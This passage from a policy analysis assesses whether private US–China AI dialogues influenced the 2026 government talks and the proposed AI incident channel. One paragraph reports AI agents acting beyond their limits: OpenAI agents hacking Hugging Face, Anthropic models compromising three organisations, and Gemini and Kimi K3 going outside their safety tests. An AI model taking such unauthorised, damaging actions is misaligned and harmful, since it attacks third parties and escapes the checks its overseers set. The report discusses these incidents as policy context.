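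Technical staff are a useful audience because they build and test the models. Concordia reached some at OpenAI, which had been absent from the first four IDAIS statements.

There is no public evidence that the briefings changed anything at OpenAI. The company's interest in slowing down can't have come from them, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Concordia could add information about whether Chinese companies might reciprocate.

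Even less is known about Google DeepMind's part in the discussions Concordia hosted, because Maxwell does not give their dates, subjects or participants. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's request for comment, but that is not evidence for or against similar contact.

Concordia could make its influence easier to judge by asking each company, a few months after the briefing, whether anyone had used it. A changed risk assessment or a shared test would be a better result than a second invitation. Even if American employees only gained a more accurate idea of Chinese safety work, that would be useful, and Concordia could measure it with a short questionnaire before and after the briefing.

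### What the governments have discussed

Official talks between the two governments would be the most important result for supporters of private dialogue. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed, and the governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese announcement gave no details. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which might cover much more. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

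On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent gave no details of how this would work, according to Lim and Kok. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

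Trump and Xi approved the incident channel a few days later in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same apart from the name of the technology. The governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the channel, but neither commits to any limit on its own AI.

### Who thought of the incident channel?

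Private experts had proposed something similar before Bessent did. In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS scientists called for an international body to coordinate incident reports. Xiao Qian called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents on 12 May 2026, four months before Bessent's proposal. Two days after Xiao, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises Xiao's and Cai's proposals.

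The idea for the channel was discussed privately before the US Treasury proposed it, but nobody has publicly named a person who took it to the Treasury. The American members of the Brookings dialogue mostly come from defence and foreign policy, while the AI talks took place between officials in charge of trade and finance. A member could still have briefed the Treasury, but that route is less obvious than it would have been if the Pentagon had proposed the channel.

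Lobbying by AI companies is another possible source of Bessent's proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, and Altman asked for fast sharing of incident reports. They spoke on 23 September, three days after Bessent announced the proposal, so the speeches can't have prompted it, but either man could have made the same case to officials privately beforehand.

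That summer's incidents are a likelier cause. In July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). After that, officials in Washington and Beijing could see why they might want to tell each other quickly that a cyberattack had been an accident.

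AI models' new hacking abilities may also explain the earlier agreement in Beijing. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to hack software, and a month later Bessent talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Between those events, the IDAIS scientists met in London and wrote about the same danger. But Tsinghua published their statement only after the Beijing summit, so it could have influenced the officials there only if they had seen it privately. It seems more likely that the scientists and the officials were reacting to the same models.

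The two presidents also had their own reasons to announce the dialogue. Hass pointed out that they knew they would meet again in September, when each would need some progress to show. Xi could present China as the responsible party on AI while asking for looser chip controls. Trump publicly rejected new limits, writing "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). A channel for warnings suited both men because it let them announce something without slowing AI development in either country.

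Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Xiao's centre, made a similar point more kindly, telling Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two countries only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the channel would be easy to set up but wondered whether the governments would use it well. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

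The evidence that private dialogues led to the official talks is weak. It is slightly better for the incident channel, because so many participants had proposed one, but officials could easily have thought of such a popular idea themselves. Private experts may have done more to make the idea respectable in Beijing than to originate it, so that Chinese officials could accept it quickly when Bessent proposed it, though only those officials could confirm this.

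### October to December 2026

Experts made suggestions for the next round of official talks, which was due in November. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie hoped for a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Fellow panellist Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible and suggested starting with limited information about a few incidents, even ones already in the news, instead of first negotiating exactly what each side must disclose. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes the discussion.

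*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a rare article that includes both Track II participants and official negotiators. For the article, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed core participants in US–China Track II talks, a California state senator and a former OpenAI engineer. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the outlet that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to get to specifics in November.

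The commentary then said the governments should agree on definitions of a major risk and a serious loss of control. It said they should also decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what would happen if one side failed to report. It is unclear how many of these suggestions came from the Track II participants, but the commentary shows that people who shape Chinese opinion were raising these issues.

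On 10 November Bessent said that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own Track II dialogue. His appearance shows that the committee can get a treasury secretary to speak, but not whether he listens to its recommendations.

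Critics of dialogue worry that it will lead the US to weaken its export controls on China. That had not happened by November. On November 16th, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

The incident channel was still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Its picture caption still described the November round as upcoming. By early December there was no public report that the round had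 taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

When the governments publish rules for the channel, evaluators will have an unusually good chance to look for influence. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have been exchanging definitions of AI risks since early 2025. If the official rules contain one of their less obvious definitions, an evaluator could trace it back to them, as Sheehan traced "deep synthesis" to Tencent. The teams could help by depositing a dated copy of their unpublished drafts with a third party before anyone knows what the governments will write.
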